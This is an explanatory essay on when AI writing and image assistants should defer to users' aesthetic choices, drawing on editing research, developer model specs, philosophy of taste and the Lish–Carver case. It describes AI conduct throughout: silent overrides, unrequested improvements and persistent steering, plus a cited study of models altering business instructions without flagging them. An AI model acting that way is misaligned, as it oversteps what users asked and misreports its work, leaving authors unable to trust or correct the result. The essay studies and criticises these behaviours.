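# When AI assistants should defer to users' aesthetic choices in creative work

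## Aesthetic choices and the three ways an assistant overrides them

An AI assistant for creative work is a program that produces text, pictures, layouts or video in response to requests in ordinary language. It uses a generative model, a system that has learned to produce such material from a very large number of examples. Text assistants use large language models (LLMs). Over a billion people use LLMs, most often for help with writing, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). Much of that help is editing, where the user already has a draft or a picture and wants to change something about it while keeping the rest as it is.

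The assistant often changes the rest too. Some of these changes fix plain mistakes, but others undo choices the user made on purpose. Choices about taste are especially hard for an assistant to recognise because they can look like mistakes.

An *aesthetic choice* is a decision about how a work looks, sounds or reads that is a matter of taste, not correctness. It differs from an error, a factual matter and a functional requirement, which the work must meet to serve its purpose.

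| | In prose | In graphic design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic choice | A one-word sentence: "Gulls." | A muted palette on a concert poster |
| Error | "recieved" | One icon in an even row sits three pixels too low |
| Factual matter | An essay dates the first Moon landing to 1968 | A map puts the venue on the wrong street |
| Functional requirement | A magazine takes at most 300 words | Drivers must be able to read a road sign at speed |

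Whether "Gulls." should be a sentence depends on what the author wants. This makes it different from the spelling of "received" or the date of the Moon landing, which anyone can look up, and from the word limit, which the magazine's editor can provide.

The same feature can therefore be an error in one person's work and a choice in another's. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) describes what people changed when they revised LLM-written text to sound like themselves. Some switched to British conventions, which an American spelling checker would flag. Some added religious language to eulogies. One participant cut a flowery phrase about someone's boundless generosity down to "an amazing man", but other people put clichés in. A list of good stylistic features would not have predicted all of these changes.

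Researchers in automatic grammar correction try to draw this boundary in their prompts. One prompt in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tells the model to fix only clear grammatical and spelling errors, and adds "Do NOT make stylistic changes". The rule is sensible, but it doesn't protect every aesthetic choice. A school handbook counts a sentence fragment as a grammatical error, so a model could follow the prompt and still correct a fragment that the writer intended.

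An assistant shows *deference* when it carries out the user's choice on a matter of taste, even if it says it disagrees. An *override* is an assistant's unrequested change to something the user chose.

### A request to correct the spelling

Take an invented case. An author gives an assistant this paragraph of 100 words and asks it to correct the spelling:

> the ferry was late again. Late the way it was always late. My father stood at the rail and smoked and watched the water and smoked. Gulls. The quay smelled of diesel. He had recieved the letter on Monday, he had not opened it. I asked if it was from her. No, he said. I wanted to move it to a seperate pocket, a dry one, before the rain got in. He looked at me. He looked at me. Behind him the town lights came on one by one. The boat came, finaly, and nobody we knew was on it

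There are three misspellings: "recieved", "seperate" and "finaly". There are also eight oddities, all of them deliberate:

- the paragraph opens with a lower-case letter;
- the second sentence is a fragment;
- the sentence about smoking strings its verbs together with "and" and uses one of them twice;
- "Gulls." stands alone;
- a comma joins two full sentences about the letter;
- the father's "No" has no quotation marks;
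- "He looked at me" comes twice;
- the last sentence has no full stop.

The assistant should correct the spelling of three words and leave everything else as it is. It doesn't have to work out which oddities are deliberate, because none of them involves spelling.

### Silent override, unrequested improvement, persistent steering

Suppose the assistant corrects the three misspelled words in the paragraph, but also capitalizes the opening "t" and adds a full stop at the end. In its message, it mentions only the spelling corrections. The other two changes are *silent overrides*, which are overrides that the assistant does not report. The message contains nothing false, and an author who trusts it will not look for other changes.

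In the same reply, the assistant changes "Gulls." to "Gulls cried overhead." and explains that it has also smoothed the rhythm, so the author knows about this change. This is an *unrequested improvement*, an addition or change that the author didn't ask for and that the assistant presents as making the work better.

The author restores "Gulls.", tells the assistant to leave it alone, and asks for a synonym for "quay". The assistant replaces "quay" but also puts the gulls crying overhead back in. This is *persistent steering*, in which the assistant reintroduces a preference the user has declined or pulls the work in the same direction over many turns. The gradual kind can happen without the user declining anything, as when twenty small edits each make a paragraph slightly smoother.

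One change can fit two of these categories. If the assistant puts the gulls back and its message doesn't mention them, the steering is also a silent override. An unrequested improvement may not be an override if the assistant adds something without changing anything the author chose.

The same thing happens with pictures. A designer asks for a new date on a poster with a muted palette, and the poster comes back with the right date and slightly richer colours. In the OpenAI user forum thread *How to preserve images during edits?*, one person complains that the model sometimes fixes on one element of an image and "won't let go". That is a fair description of how persistent steering appears to a user, though a single complaint doesn't show how often it happens.

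In a study of prose revision, Abdulhai and colleagues gave LLMs student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked for several kinds of revision. One student had written that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for such cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready. Replacing the colloquial "perks" and "cons" is a matter of taste, but the model also dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, which now contradicts the conclusion it should support. The study was mainly about shifts of meaning, and the models also had an expert's feedback on each essay, some of it about content, so a request for spelling corrections alone would be a cleaner test.

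Models may do more than a request calls for because they misread the task. Some of the more detailed evidence comes from computer code, where taste hardly enters. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), researchers collected 530 repairs by five leading models that fixed the program but changed far more of it than necessary, and had GPT-5.5 sort them by type. The models mainly restructured how data moved through the program or added defensive checks, rather than making extra stylistic edits. The researchers concluded that the models behaved as if asked for robust code, when the job was to recover what the programmer had intended. That is an interpretation of outputs, but it fits the ferry paragraph. An assistant that treats "correct the spelling" as "make this a better paragraph" will change much more than the spelling. Ordinary grammar requests seem to invite the same misreading. *The Impact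 of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), citing earlier work by Zhan and colleagues, reports that LLMs given no limits on their edits routinely mix necessary corrections with subjective changes to fluency.

### Why anything in the work can change

Overrides also have a mechanical cause. An assistant usually produces the whole text or image again, whereas a copy editor with a pencil leaves most of the page untouched because changing it takes effort.

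A language model typically writes from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Diab (2026) points out in *Reviser* that such a model can't change a token once it has written it, so it can only add more text after a mistake. To correct three words in the ferry paragraph, the model therefore has to write all 100 words again, with the original in view. To keep "Gulls.", it has to predict "Gulls" and then a full stop, where most writers would have continued with a verb.

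Each word a model reproduces is a chance for an unintended change, so longer texts are more at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a model copied each word correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The 97 words that should stay would all survive about 91% of the time (0.999⁹⁷ ≈ 0.91), but 3,000 words would all survive only about 5% of the time. Real models may copy far better than this, and their errors are not independent.

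One possible remedy is a model that edits in place. Diab built one that moves a cursor through the draft and inserts or deletes tokens, so it doesn't have to regenerate unchanged text. It scored higher on a standard editing benchmark than a rewriting model of the same size trained on the same examples, and it needed a third as many steps. But the rewriting model was better at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone. Both models were tiny by current standards, so these results may not apply to the ones people use.

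Editing tools have not reduced the damage large models do so far, at least in the one comparison in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). Models carried out twenty edits in a row on professional documents, and the study measured damage to content, not to matters of taste. Normally the models wrote out whole files. When four of them were given tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which would have let them change only the relevant lines, the documents came out worse by a further 6% on average. The models mostly used the tools to write files out again. The toolset was basic, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Even so, regeneration seems to be only part of the explanation, because a model that can make a small change must also choose to make it.

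Image models regenerate too. Many start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, guided by the request and the original. Wang, Chen and colleagues explain in *SR-Edit* (2026) that this process works on the whole image at once, so a successful edit can still alter backgrounds, textures and even faces. In the editing model they examined, most of the change outside the target area was faint and scattered. But in *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), Qwen-Image-Edit visibly altered a fox in one picture and a woman's appearance in another, though neither was part of the request.

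An image model may change parts of a picture outside the area the user marks for editing. Users of OpenAI's image models can supply a mask, a second image that shows which part to edit, but according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, the model uses the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. *Preservation* is the general term for how well an edit leaves everything outside the request unchanged, and *CoCoEdit* (2026) still lists it as "a conspicuous challenge" for image editors.

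How readily a model rewrites also depends on its *post-training*. This is the training after a model has learned to predict text or images, and it shapes how the model responds to requests. Developers show the model examples of the responses they want, or reward the responses that people or automatic graders prefer. In OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024), an announcement of an editing window for ChatGPT, the company describes using post-training to settle exactly this matter: it taught the model GPT-4o to make a targeted edit when the user had selected a passage, and otherwise to favour a rewrite. An author who pasted in the ferry paragraph without highlighting anything would have been on the rewriting side of that line. (Post-training also has a part in a model's *default taste*, the style it produces when nobody specifies one.)

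### Control, ownership and the final say

When an assistant overrides a user's choice, the user loses something even if the new version is good. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) helps explain what is at stake, drawing on interviews with nine professional and nine non-professional writers. Each writer spent 15 minutes with one of three writing assistants. All three added up to about 100 words at the end of the writer's text, but one looked like a chat partner, one had sliders and menus, and one was a magic quill. The researchers then asked about *control*, the writer's sense of directing what happens, and *ownership*, how far the writer regards the result as their own work.

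The writers felt in control in different ways. Some exercised control explicitly, by pressing a button, setting a slider or giving an instruction. The sliders did nothing, but they still made some writers feel more in control, while one noticed that turning down the verbosity had no effect. Others exercised control implicitly, through the text they had already written, which the model would pick up and continue. The researchers call a third kind "writing process control", which means being able to keep working in one's usual way.

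Who has the final say is a question of this third kind. One participant felt in charge because she could delete the sentences she disliked and keep the others. For other writers, being able to delete text afterward was not enough. One novelist described writing as inviting his subconscious to surprise him, and large blocks of generated text got in the way of that. Another works by improvisation and wanted the assistant to fit in without "telegraphing my intentions outright". Both could have deleted everything the assistant wrote, but that would not have undone the interruption.

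Writers may feel that a text is theirs because of its style, its ideas, or the effort they put into it. The title of Carrera and colleagues' paper comes from one novelist's story about 1950s pancake batter. People felt they were cheating when they only had to add water, so the makers had them add an egg. If a writer's sense of ownership depends on style, a spelling correction that also smooths the sentences takes away the part that mattered, even if every idea survives. Carrera and colleagues report that professionals tended to stress style and the others ideas, though later in the paper they give more weight to the interface than to the type of writer. With only eighteen people across three interfaces, the effects of interface and writer type are hard to separate. The assistants in the study also never changed the writers' own words, so applying these ideas to overrides is an inference,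 though a natural one.

The distinction matters because a common definition of control is too weak for editing. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 62 papers on creative systems and counted a user as having "full control" if they could remove or alter what the AI contributed. In one of those studies, people who did the final editing felt more agency and ownership, which is a good reason to want at least that much control. The writer of the ferry paragraph has full control by this definition because they can type the lower-case "t" back in, but they have to notice the capital first. A writer can compare 100 words with the original by eye in a minute or two, but few will do it for a whole novel.

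## Deciding when the user's choice should stand

Users won't catch every change, so a lot depends on what the assistant decides before it makes any. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Whose work is it?
2. Is the point one of taste?
3. Did the user choose it or leave it open?
4. Does it affect anyone else?
5. Can the user undo the result?

Depending on the answers, the assistant should comply, comply and comment, ask, or decline. Complying includes leaving alone whatever the request doesn't cover.

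Ownership comes first because it determines who has the final say, and professions differ a good deal on who that is. The Dramatists Guild of America, an association of playwrights, tells its members that nobody, including the director, may change their scripts without their consent. A film studio that buys a screenplay can normally hire someone else to rewrite it. An assistant should assume that the work belongs to the person asking unless something in the conversation, such as a company's brand guide, suggests otherwise. Owners can also leave the choice to the assistant, as when someone asks for "a birthday poem for my sister, any style you like."

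Deference doesn't apply to errors, factual matters or functional requirements. The assistant should fix such problems when the request covers them and mention them when it doesn't. A designer who asks for a new date on a poster will be glad to hear that the small print contains the misspelling "recieved", and can then decide whether to correct it.

The third question is whether the user has made a choice or left it open. A novelist who asks for a cover without mentioning colour has left the colour to the assistant, while one who supplies a finished cover in muted green has chosen it. When the assistant can't tell whether an oddity is deliberate, it should leave it alone, because the user can still ask for a change to an accidental oddity but may never notice that the assistant removed a deliberate one. It should ask only when it can't do the job without an answer.

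Most matters of taste affect other people only in that some of them won't like the result, which justifies a comment from the assistant at most. The assistant should decline only when the result could seriously hurt someone.

The assistant can use the last question to decide when to check with the user before acting. A user can undo an edit to a draft in seconds, but can't recall 5,000 printed posters. Being easy to undo doesn't justify overriding the user's choice, though, because the user can't undo a silent override without first noticing it.

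| The request | Answers that matter | What the assistant should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the spelling in a story where "Gulls." stands alone | The author's own work; taste; chosen | Comply, and leave "Gulls." as it is |
| Remove every quotation mark from a 300-page novel, though readers may lose track of who is speaking | Taste; chosen; easy to undo | Comply and comment |
| Design a cover, with no word about colour | Taste; left open | Comply, and pick a colour that suits the book |
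| Merge a poster's layers and save it over the only editable copy | Hard to undo | Ask first |
| Shrink the overdose warning on a medicine leaflet until nobody can read it | Functional requirement; could injure people | Decline that part, and say so |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The two developers' published guidance supports most of this, although little of it concerns taste directly. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so making substantive edits to the content would be too liberal.

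The essay example is close to creative work, and it shows how much the wording of a request matters. Flow is a matter of taste. If the ferry paragraph's author asks for better flow, the assistant may work on the rhythm, and smoothing "smoked and watched the water and smoked" would be a fair attempt, but it may not change who the letter is from. If the author asks for spelling corrections, the assistant may not change the rhythm or the letter's sender.

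Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider things that a request leaves out. One is the user's final goal. A person who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. Another is the standards that users wouldn't think to state, such as staying in the same programming language. In prose, a similar standard would be keeping an author's British spelling. A third is autonomy, which includes the user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. This is "comply and comment", and using a sentence fragment in one's own story is at least as clearly a decision within the user's purview as how to fix a bug.

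Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But the constitution also lists unnecessary clarifying questions on simple tasks among the things that make Claude annoying, so asking about all eight oddities in the ferry paragraph would also be a mistake.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) says the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, but never "overstep" by pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. The model may push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, while respecting the user's final decision. On longer tasks, it must keep to the scope agreed with the user, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would give much better results, the model should say so and seek approval. These rules would exclude most unrequested improvements, although OpenAI's examples are about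 travel bookings and software, not stylistic choices such as punctuation.

OpenAI also ranks instructions by authority. Rules that nobody can change come first, followed by OpenAI's adjustable rules, developers' instructions for the products they build on the model, and users' instructions. "Guidelines" come last, and context alone can override them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and puts tone and style among the guidelines. Truthfulness is a firmer default, which only an explicit instruction can change. This suggests that users don't have to announce a style for it to count. A draft full of fragments and missing quotation marks is context, and it should be enough to override the model's default taste.

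OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models have to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. The new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the new version also drops most of the old rules about style.

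A model that looks beyond the literal request could be better or worse for creative work. It might leave the one-word sentence "Gulls." alone because it has understood the paragraph, or it might conclude that the author would really prefer a full sentence. The revised Model Spec addresses the second risk. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise considerations and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. This is also a good rule for editors. Even if an assistant correctly predicts that the author will add a missing full stop next week, it should leave the full stop out until the author decides to add it.

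Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what a person prefers. According to Mowshowitz, the model should use this history without generalising too far from it or letting it override the details of the request. For example, an author who liked tidy punctuation in a cover letter hasn't necessarily asked for it in a story. OpenAI also now lets users explicitly change its rule about limiting side effects, which nobody could change before. An author who wants a free rewrite can therefore ask for one, and the assistant can provide it.

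Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That is a weakness for this subject because the difficult cases are those where the assistant's version might well be better.

A written standard also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Under its constitution, Claude should be open about any part of a task that it isn't doing properly. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms or an HR policy, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without flagging it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models over 65 of these overrides,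 they admitted substituting their own judgement in about three-quarters of the cases. The study didn't measure taste, and the gap was widest in areas such as law, HR and healthcare, where an instruction is more likely to affect other people, so the rate for a stylistic choice such as sentence fragments could be quite different.

### Reasons to defer

Human editors have similar norms. *The Chicago Manual of Style*, the standard guide for American book editors, advises them not to tamper with unusual figures of speech, and to know when to make a change and when only to suggest one. University writing tutors are often stricter. Stephen North argued in "The Idea of a Writing Center" (1984) that their job is to produce better writers, not better writing, and a student whose tutor fixes the essay may learn very little. That reason applies to an assistant only when the user wants to learn. Askell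 and colleagues make the same distinction. They say it's fine for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, but that the situation changes if they have said they want to improve their own skills.

The most familiar argument for deferring to the user is that if a story is supposed to be the author's, the author should make the choices that give it its character. This argument is strong for a memoir or a eulogy and much weaker for a product description, which the seller may be happy to hand over entirely.

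A second argument, that nobody has the authority to settle matters of taste, is too strong as stated. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume argued that some people judge art better than others because they have practised, compared many works and set aside their prejudices. He took the shared verdict of such critics to be the standard of taste. Most people who have worked with a good editor will have some sympathy with Hume.

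But judging well doesn't by itself entitle someone to decide for another person. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant describes a young poet who believes his poem is beautiful and won't give up the belief just because the public and his friends disagree. He changes his mind later, after practice has sharpened his judgement. Kant thinks the poet is right to wait, since a judgement of taste has to be one's own.

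Philosophers now discuss this as aesthetic testimony, the question of whether a person can come to know that something is beautiful or ugly by being told. Richard Wollheim held that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience and that people can hardly ever pass them on. Robert Hopkins, in "How to Be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony" (2011), separates two versions of that view. On one, testimony doesn't supply knowledge about beauty at all. On the other, which Hopkins prefers, it may supply the knowledge, but a further norm makes it illegitimate to rely on it. C. Thi Nguyen's "Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement" (2020) suggests why such a norm might exist. People who engage with art try to get it right, much as players try to win a game, but the value lies mostly in the trying. Someone who looks up the solution to a puzzle gets the right answer but misses the activity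 that makes the puzzle worth doing.

These philosophers disagree about what a person can learn from someone else's taste, but none of the positions gives much support to overrides. If testimony about taste is worthless, the assistant has no business acting on its own verdict. If it's valuable, the assistant should offer it, and the user can learn something. An override skips the step at which the user would have considered the advice. (The debate is mainly about judging works, not making them, so this is an extension of it. People also act on borrowed taste all the time, as when they see a film because a friend liked it. A writer who says "I trust your ear, fix the rhythm" is doing the same, and the assistant should go ahead.)

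The third argument is that a popular assistant with strong preferences affects millions of people, whereas a human editor with similarly strong preferences affects a few dozen authors. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested a related effect in "Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content" (2024). They had people write very short stories and offered some of them story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, with the largest gains among less creative writers, but the stories with AI ideas were also more similar to one another. The study tested supplying ideas, not editing, and the writers were free to ignore the ideas.

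The result also counts partly against deference. If each writer gains and only the collection suffers, a writer has no selfish reason to refuse the help. But the loss of variety does show that an assistant shouldn't push its taste on people who have already chosen differently. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. Training them to decide which sentences to keep would similarly make it a judge of prose style on that scale.

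### Reasons to intervene

A first-time novelist may not know that many readers take a comma between two full sentences for a mistake, and so may never have considered an alternative. This lack of expertise is a good reason for the assistant to intervene, but one sentence about how readers tend to react is enough. The novelist can then make an informed choice to keep the comma or change it.

An author's preference can reasonably outweigh those of perhaps thousands of readers, odd as it seems, because authors choose their audiences and an assistant can only guess what readers will accept, based on what is usual. Cormac McCarthy left out quotation marks for most of his career, and *The Road* won a Pulitzer Prize without them. An assistant that put them back for the sake of the reader would have misjudged his readers as well as overridden his choice.

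An appeal to the user's own goals is harder to answer. Suppose the writer of the ferry paragraph wants a literary agent, and the assistant correctly predicts that agents will see the lower-case opening as carelessness. The choice then works against the writer's goal. But the writer may also want the story to begin in the middle of something, and may accept a few more rejections to keep that effect. The assistant can estimate how much the opening will hurt the writer's chances, but only the writer can decide whether the effect matters more.

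All three arguments are good reasons to speak up, but they support overriding the user only if speaking up isn't enough. Sometimes it isn't, because people ignore good advice, so a policy of deference will leave some works worse than they could have been. In one famous case, an editor went beyond giving advice.

### Gordon Lish and Raymond Carver

In 1980 Gordon Lish, Raymond Carver's editor at Knopf, cut the manuscript of Carver's second major story collection by more than half, rewrote endings and changed titles. In a letter that July, Carver begged him to stop production and said he might never write another story if the book came out in that form. Lish went ahead, and Carver gave way within days. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love* appeared in 1981 and made Carver one of the most influential story writers in America. Critics admired its spareness, which was largely Lish's work.

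Applying the five questions shows clearly that Lish should have deferred to Carver. The stories were Carver's, and he had made his choices and defended them in writing. Some of the cuts also went beyond taste, because they changed what happened in the stories. Publication is also very hard to reverse. A version close to the original manuscript, titled *Beginners*, came out only in 2009, two decades after Carver's death. Lish was free to argue, and Knopf could have declined to publish. Carver's eventual agreement does little to justify the cuts, since he agreed under pressure to someone who controlled his publication. An AI assistant that keeps steering can get the same kind of agreement from a user who is tired of restoring the same sentence.

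But if Lish had followed this procedure, a celebrated book might not exist in the form that made it celebrated. That is a real drawback of deference, though its size is unclear because nobody published the uncut manuscript in 1981 to see how critics would receive it. One story allows a partial comparison. In "A Small, Good Thing", a car hits a boy on his birthday, and a baker keeps telephoning the parents about the cake they never collected. Lish cut the story to a fraction of its length, renamed it "The Bath", and ended it with the telephone ringing and the boy's fate unknown. Carver later published a long version, in which the boy dies and the baker gives the parents warm bread. That version won first prize in the O. Henry Awards, an annual American prize for short stories. Stephen King, reviewing a biography of Carver in 2009, much preferred it to "The Bath".

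Critics acclaimed both writers' choices, which doesn't settle who was right. The case is also famous because the result was good. People rarely write about manuscripts that heavy editing made duller, so one success is weak evidence of how often overrides succeed.

Lish's position also differed from an assistant's. He applied an unusual taste to a few authors, and his job and reputation depended on the results. Carver could see every cut and knew who was responsible. An assistant that cut everyone's stories in half would impose an imitation of Lish's style on many writers, most of whom had asked for something else.

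### Deference and flattery

An assistant that carries out choices it considers bad may look like a flatterer. AI researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of what is accurate or useful. Constantin reports that under the 2026 Model Spec, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

The objection confuses what the assistant does with what it says it thinks. Suppose the author asks whether the missing full stop at the end of the ferry paragraph works, and the assistant thinks it looks like a typing error. If the assistant says so and leaves the ending alone, it defers while giving an honest opinion. If it calls the ending brilliant and leaves it alone, it defers but flatters the author. If it calls the ending brilliant and adds the full stop anyway, it flatters the author and overrides their choice.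 An assistant can therefore be sycophantic without being deferential, and correcting sycophancy means changing what the assistant says.

Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) sets a high standard for honesty. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as saying that you love a gift you dislike. It may keep an opinion to itself, however. An assistant that corrects three spellings doesn't have to review the paragraph, but if the author asks for a review, it has to be truthful. The constitution also forbids Claude to do deliberately poor work while implying that it's the best it can do. An assistant that dislikes the muted palette a user chose is therefore not deferring to the user if it produces a lifeless version to make a point.

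The objection is partly right. An assistant's honest comment is only useful if its opinion is independent of the user's, and a sycophantic model may come to "agree" with a choice simply because the user made it. Letting the user's choice stand does not prevent this. But freely rewriting people's work would not make the assistant more honest about it, and would also take the choice away from them.

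### Grey text on a white page

Some choices are only partly a matter of taste. Suppose a designer asks an assistant to increase the line spacing in the captions of an online exhibition, which are pale grey (#999999) on white. The grey looks elegant, but some visitors won't be able to read the captions.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible web pages, give a way to measure this. The contrast ratio between two colours is

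(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05),

where L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one. Relative luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. In #999999, the red, green and blue values are each 153 out of 255, or 0.6. Screens don't emit light in proportion to these values, so the standard applies a correction, which gives a luminance of about 0.319. The ratio is then 1.05 / 0.369, or about 2.85 to 1. At the level that most organisations aim for, the minimum is 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text and 3 to 1 for large text, so this grey fails both. The lightest neutral grey that passes for ordinary text on white is #767676, at about 4.54 to 1.

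The assistant should change the spacing, leave the colour alone, and mention the problem in a sentence or two, giving the two contrast ratios and the grey that would pass. It should speak up because the choice affects people who aren't in the conversation, and because the designer may not know the ratio, which is hard to judge by eye, especially on a good monitor.

If a designer's pale grey captions may be hard for readers with poor eyesight to see, the assistant should say so rather than change the colour straight away, because it knows very little about the page. The site may have a high-contrast mode, the grey may be a placeholder for a draft, or it may appear in twenty other places, so that darkening it in one would make the page inconsistent. Those readers may matter more than the designer's taste, but the designer can fix the problem in a few seconds once told about it. If the designer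 replies that the grey stays, the assistant should accept that. If the text were dosage instructions, the possible harm would be much greater, and the assistant could reasonably decline to set them in that grey. If the designer had asked for an accessible page, darkening the grey would be part of the job.

A rule set by someone else can override the user's choice, depending on who set it. If the designer's employer runs the assistant and has told it that all text must meet the 4.5 to 1 minimum, the colour is no longer the designer's to choose. Both companies rank such an instruction above the user's wishes in ordinary cases. OpenAI places developers above users, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude should generally side with the operator, their word for a business that deploys the model. So the assistant should darken the grey and say that it has done so. Claude should also always be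 willing to tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't say why, so a designer who wants the old colour back will know to ask the employer.

The case is different when a freelance designer pastes in a client's brief with the same rule, because both developers treat instructions inside a shared document as information, not orders. The assistant has more reason to comment on the grey, since the captions now fail a requirement that the designer has presumably agreed to meet. But the designer answers to the client and may already have agreed on an exception with them. The assistant should point out the conflict and leave the grey as it is until the designer decides.

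## Working out what the user has asked for and chosen

An assistant can correct the spelling in the ferry paragraph without knowing what the author intended, but other requests are harder. If the author asks for a proofread, which covers punctuation, the assistant has to judge whether the missing full stop is a choice or a *slip*, something the author didn't mean to do. If the author asks for another paragraph in the same style, the assistant has to decide which oddities belong to the style.

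Lists of errors don't settle whether a user made a mistake or a choice. Linguists don't broadly agree on a definition of a misspelling, according to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), and the word implies that the author made a mistake. Some of the prompts in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* include a standard list of 25 error types, which illustrates spelling errors with "color" corrected to "colour". That correction would override an American novelist's choice of spelling.

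### Evidence that the user meant it

An explicit instruction about the current work is the best evidence of what the user has chosen. If the user writes "leave 'Gulls.' alone", the assistant has nothing to infer. The main problem in practice is that models can lose track of such instructions over many turns.

General statements about taste are less reliable. For *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make 750 comparisons between situations in which they might want an AI to draft something. People ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it didn't affect their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. The study was about when people want help, not about style, but a user who says "I like spare prose" may similarly be describing a taste that their own drafts don't show. When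 that happens, the draft is the better guide.

A choice that the user has restored is almost as good as an instruction, because the user has seen both versions and picked one. An author who puts "Gulls." back has shown that the fragment is deliberate, which makes it more likely that the other fragment is deliberate too. Restoring "Gulls." is much weaker evidence that the author intended the comma in the sentence about the letter.

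A user leaving the assistant's wording unchanged is only weak evidence that they approve of it, and the assistant shouldn't assume that they do. After the 81 participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* revised their LLM drafts, an automatic measure of style still placed the results closer to LLM writing than to the participants' own unassisted writing. Yet the participants rated the revised and unassisted texts as equally representative of themselves. They may not have noticed what remained of the model's style, or may not have minded it.

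Earlier drafts are most useful when they show a change. If the author changed "Gulls cried overhead." to "Gulls." in the latest draft, they have already considered the full sentence and rejected it. An oddity that has survived five drafts unchanged is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice, because people overlook their own mistakes.

Often the assistant has only the work itself to go on, and then it can look for consistency. One participant in the same study added two sentences containing the word "anotjer" and two commas with no space after them. "Anotjer" looks like a typo. The missing spaces look like a habit, because the same person had left out the space after all six commas in their unassisted writing. Across all participants' unassisted writing, 861 commas had a space after them and 13 did not. Correcting both the typo and the spacing lowered the measured resemblance to that person's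 unassisted writing from 0.80 to 0.70.

A consistent pattern in a user's writing may be a habit rather than a choice. Someone who writes "recieved" every time would probably still want to know it's misspelled. Some choices, such as how to open a story, occur only once, so consistency can't help identify them.

Another method, tested by Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, is to have a model correct each sentence eight times and keep only the edits that recur often enough. The idea is that a real error usually has one obvious correction, while there are many ways to make a sentence more fluent. On a set of English texts with few errors, the method raised the share of one small model's edits that matched human corrections from 20% to 38%, but lowered the share of errors it corrected from 62% to 33%.

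The method measured grammar, not taste, and would probably protect only some of the choices in the ferry paragraph. Rewrites of "Gulls." would vary, so the vote would discard them. But nearly every rewrite would capitalise the first word and add a final full stop, so the lowercase opening and missing full stop would look like errors.

*Larger Context Window* found that models also overcorrect less when they receive several sentences at once. It suggests that a longer input spreads the model's attention more thinly, so the drop in overcorrection may not mean that the models had noticed the writer's habits.

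### Samples of the user's past work

When a single paragraph doesn't show whether a writer left out quotation marks on purpose, an assistant can check the writer's earlier work. If none of five earlier stories uses them, the omission is probably deliberate. The comparison works best within a genre, because a novelist who omits quotation marks in fiction may well use them in a grant application.

Checking for a feature is easier than reproducing a whole style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggled to imitate an everyday author's style when given a few writing samples but no description of the style.

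A rougher match may still help. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested this with 176 people, who each wrote an email without AI, a proposal with generic AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI style coach. Each suggestion was one sentence long and appeared only on request. Half the participants first supplied a short writing sample. GPT-4o reduced each sample to five descriptions of the writer's style, covering features such as tone, formality and sentence structure, and the system added these to the prompt for each suggestion.

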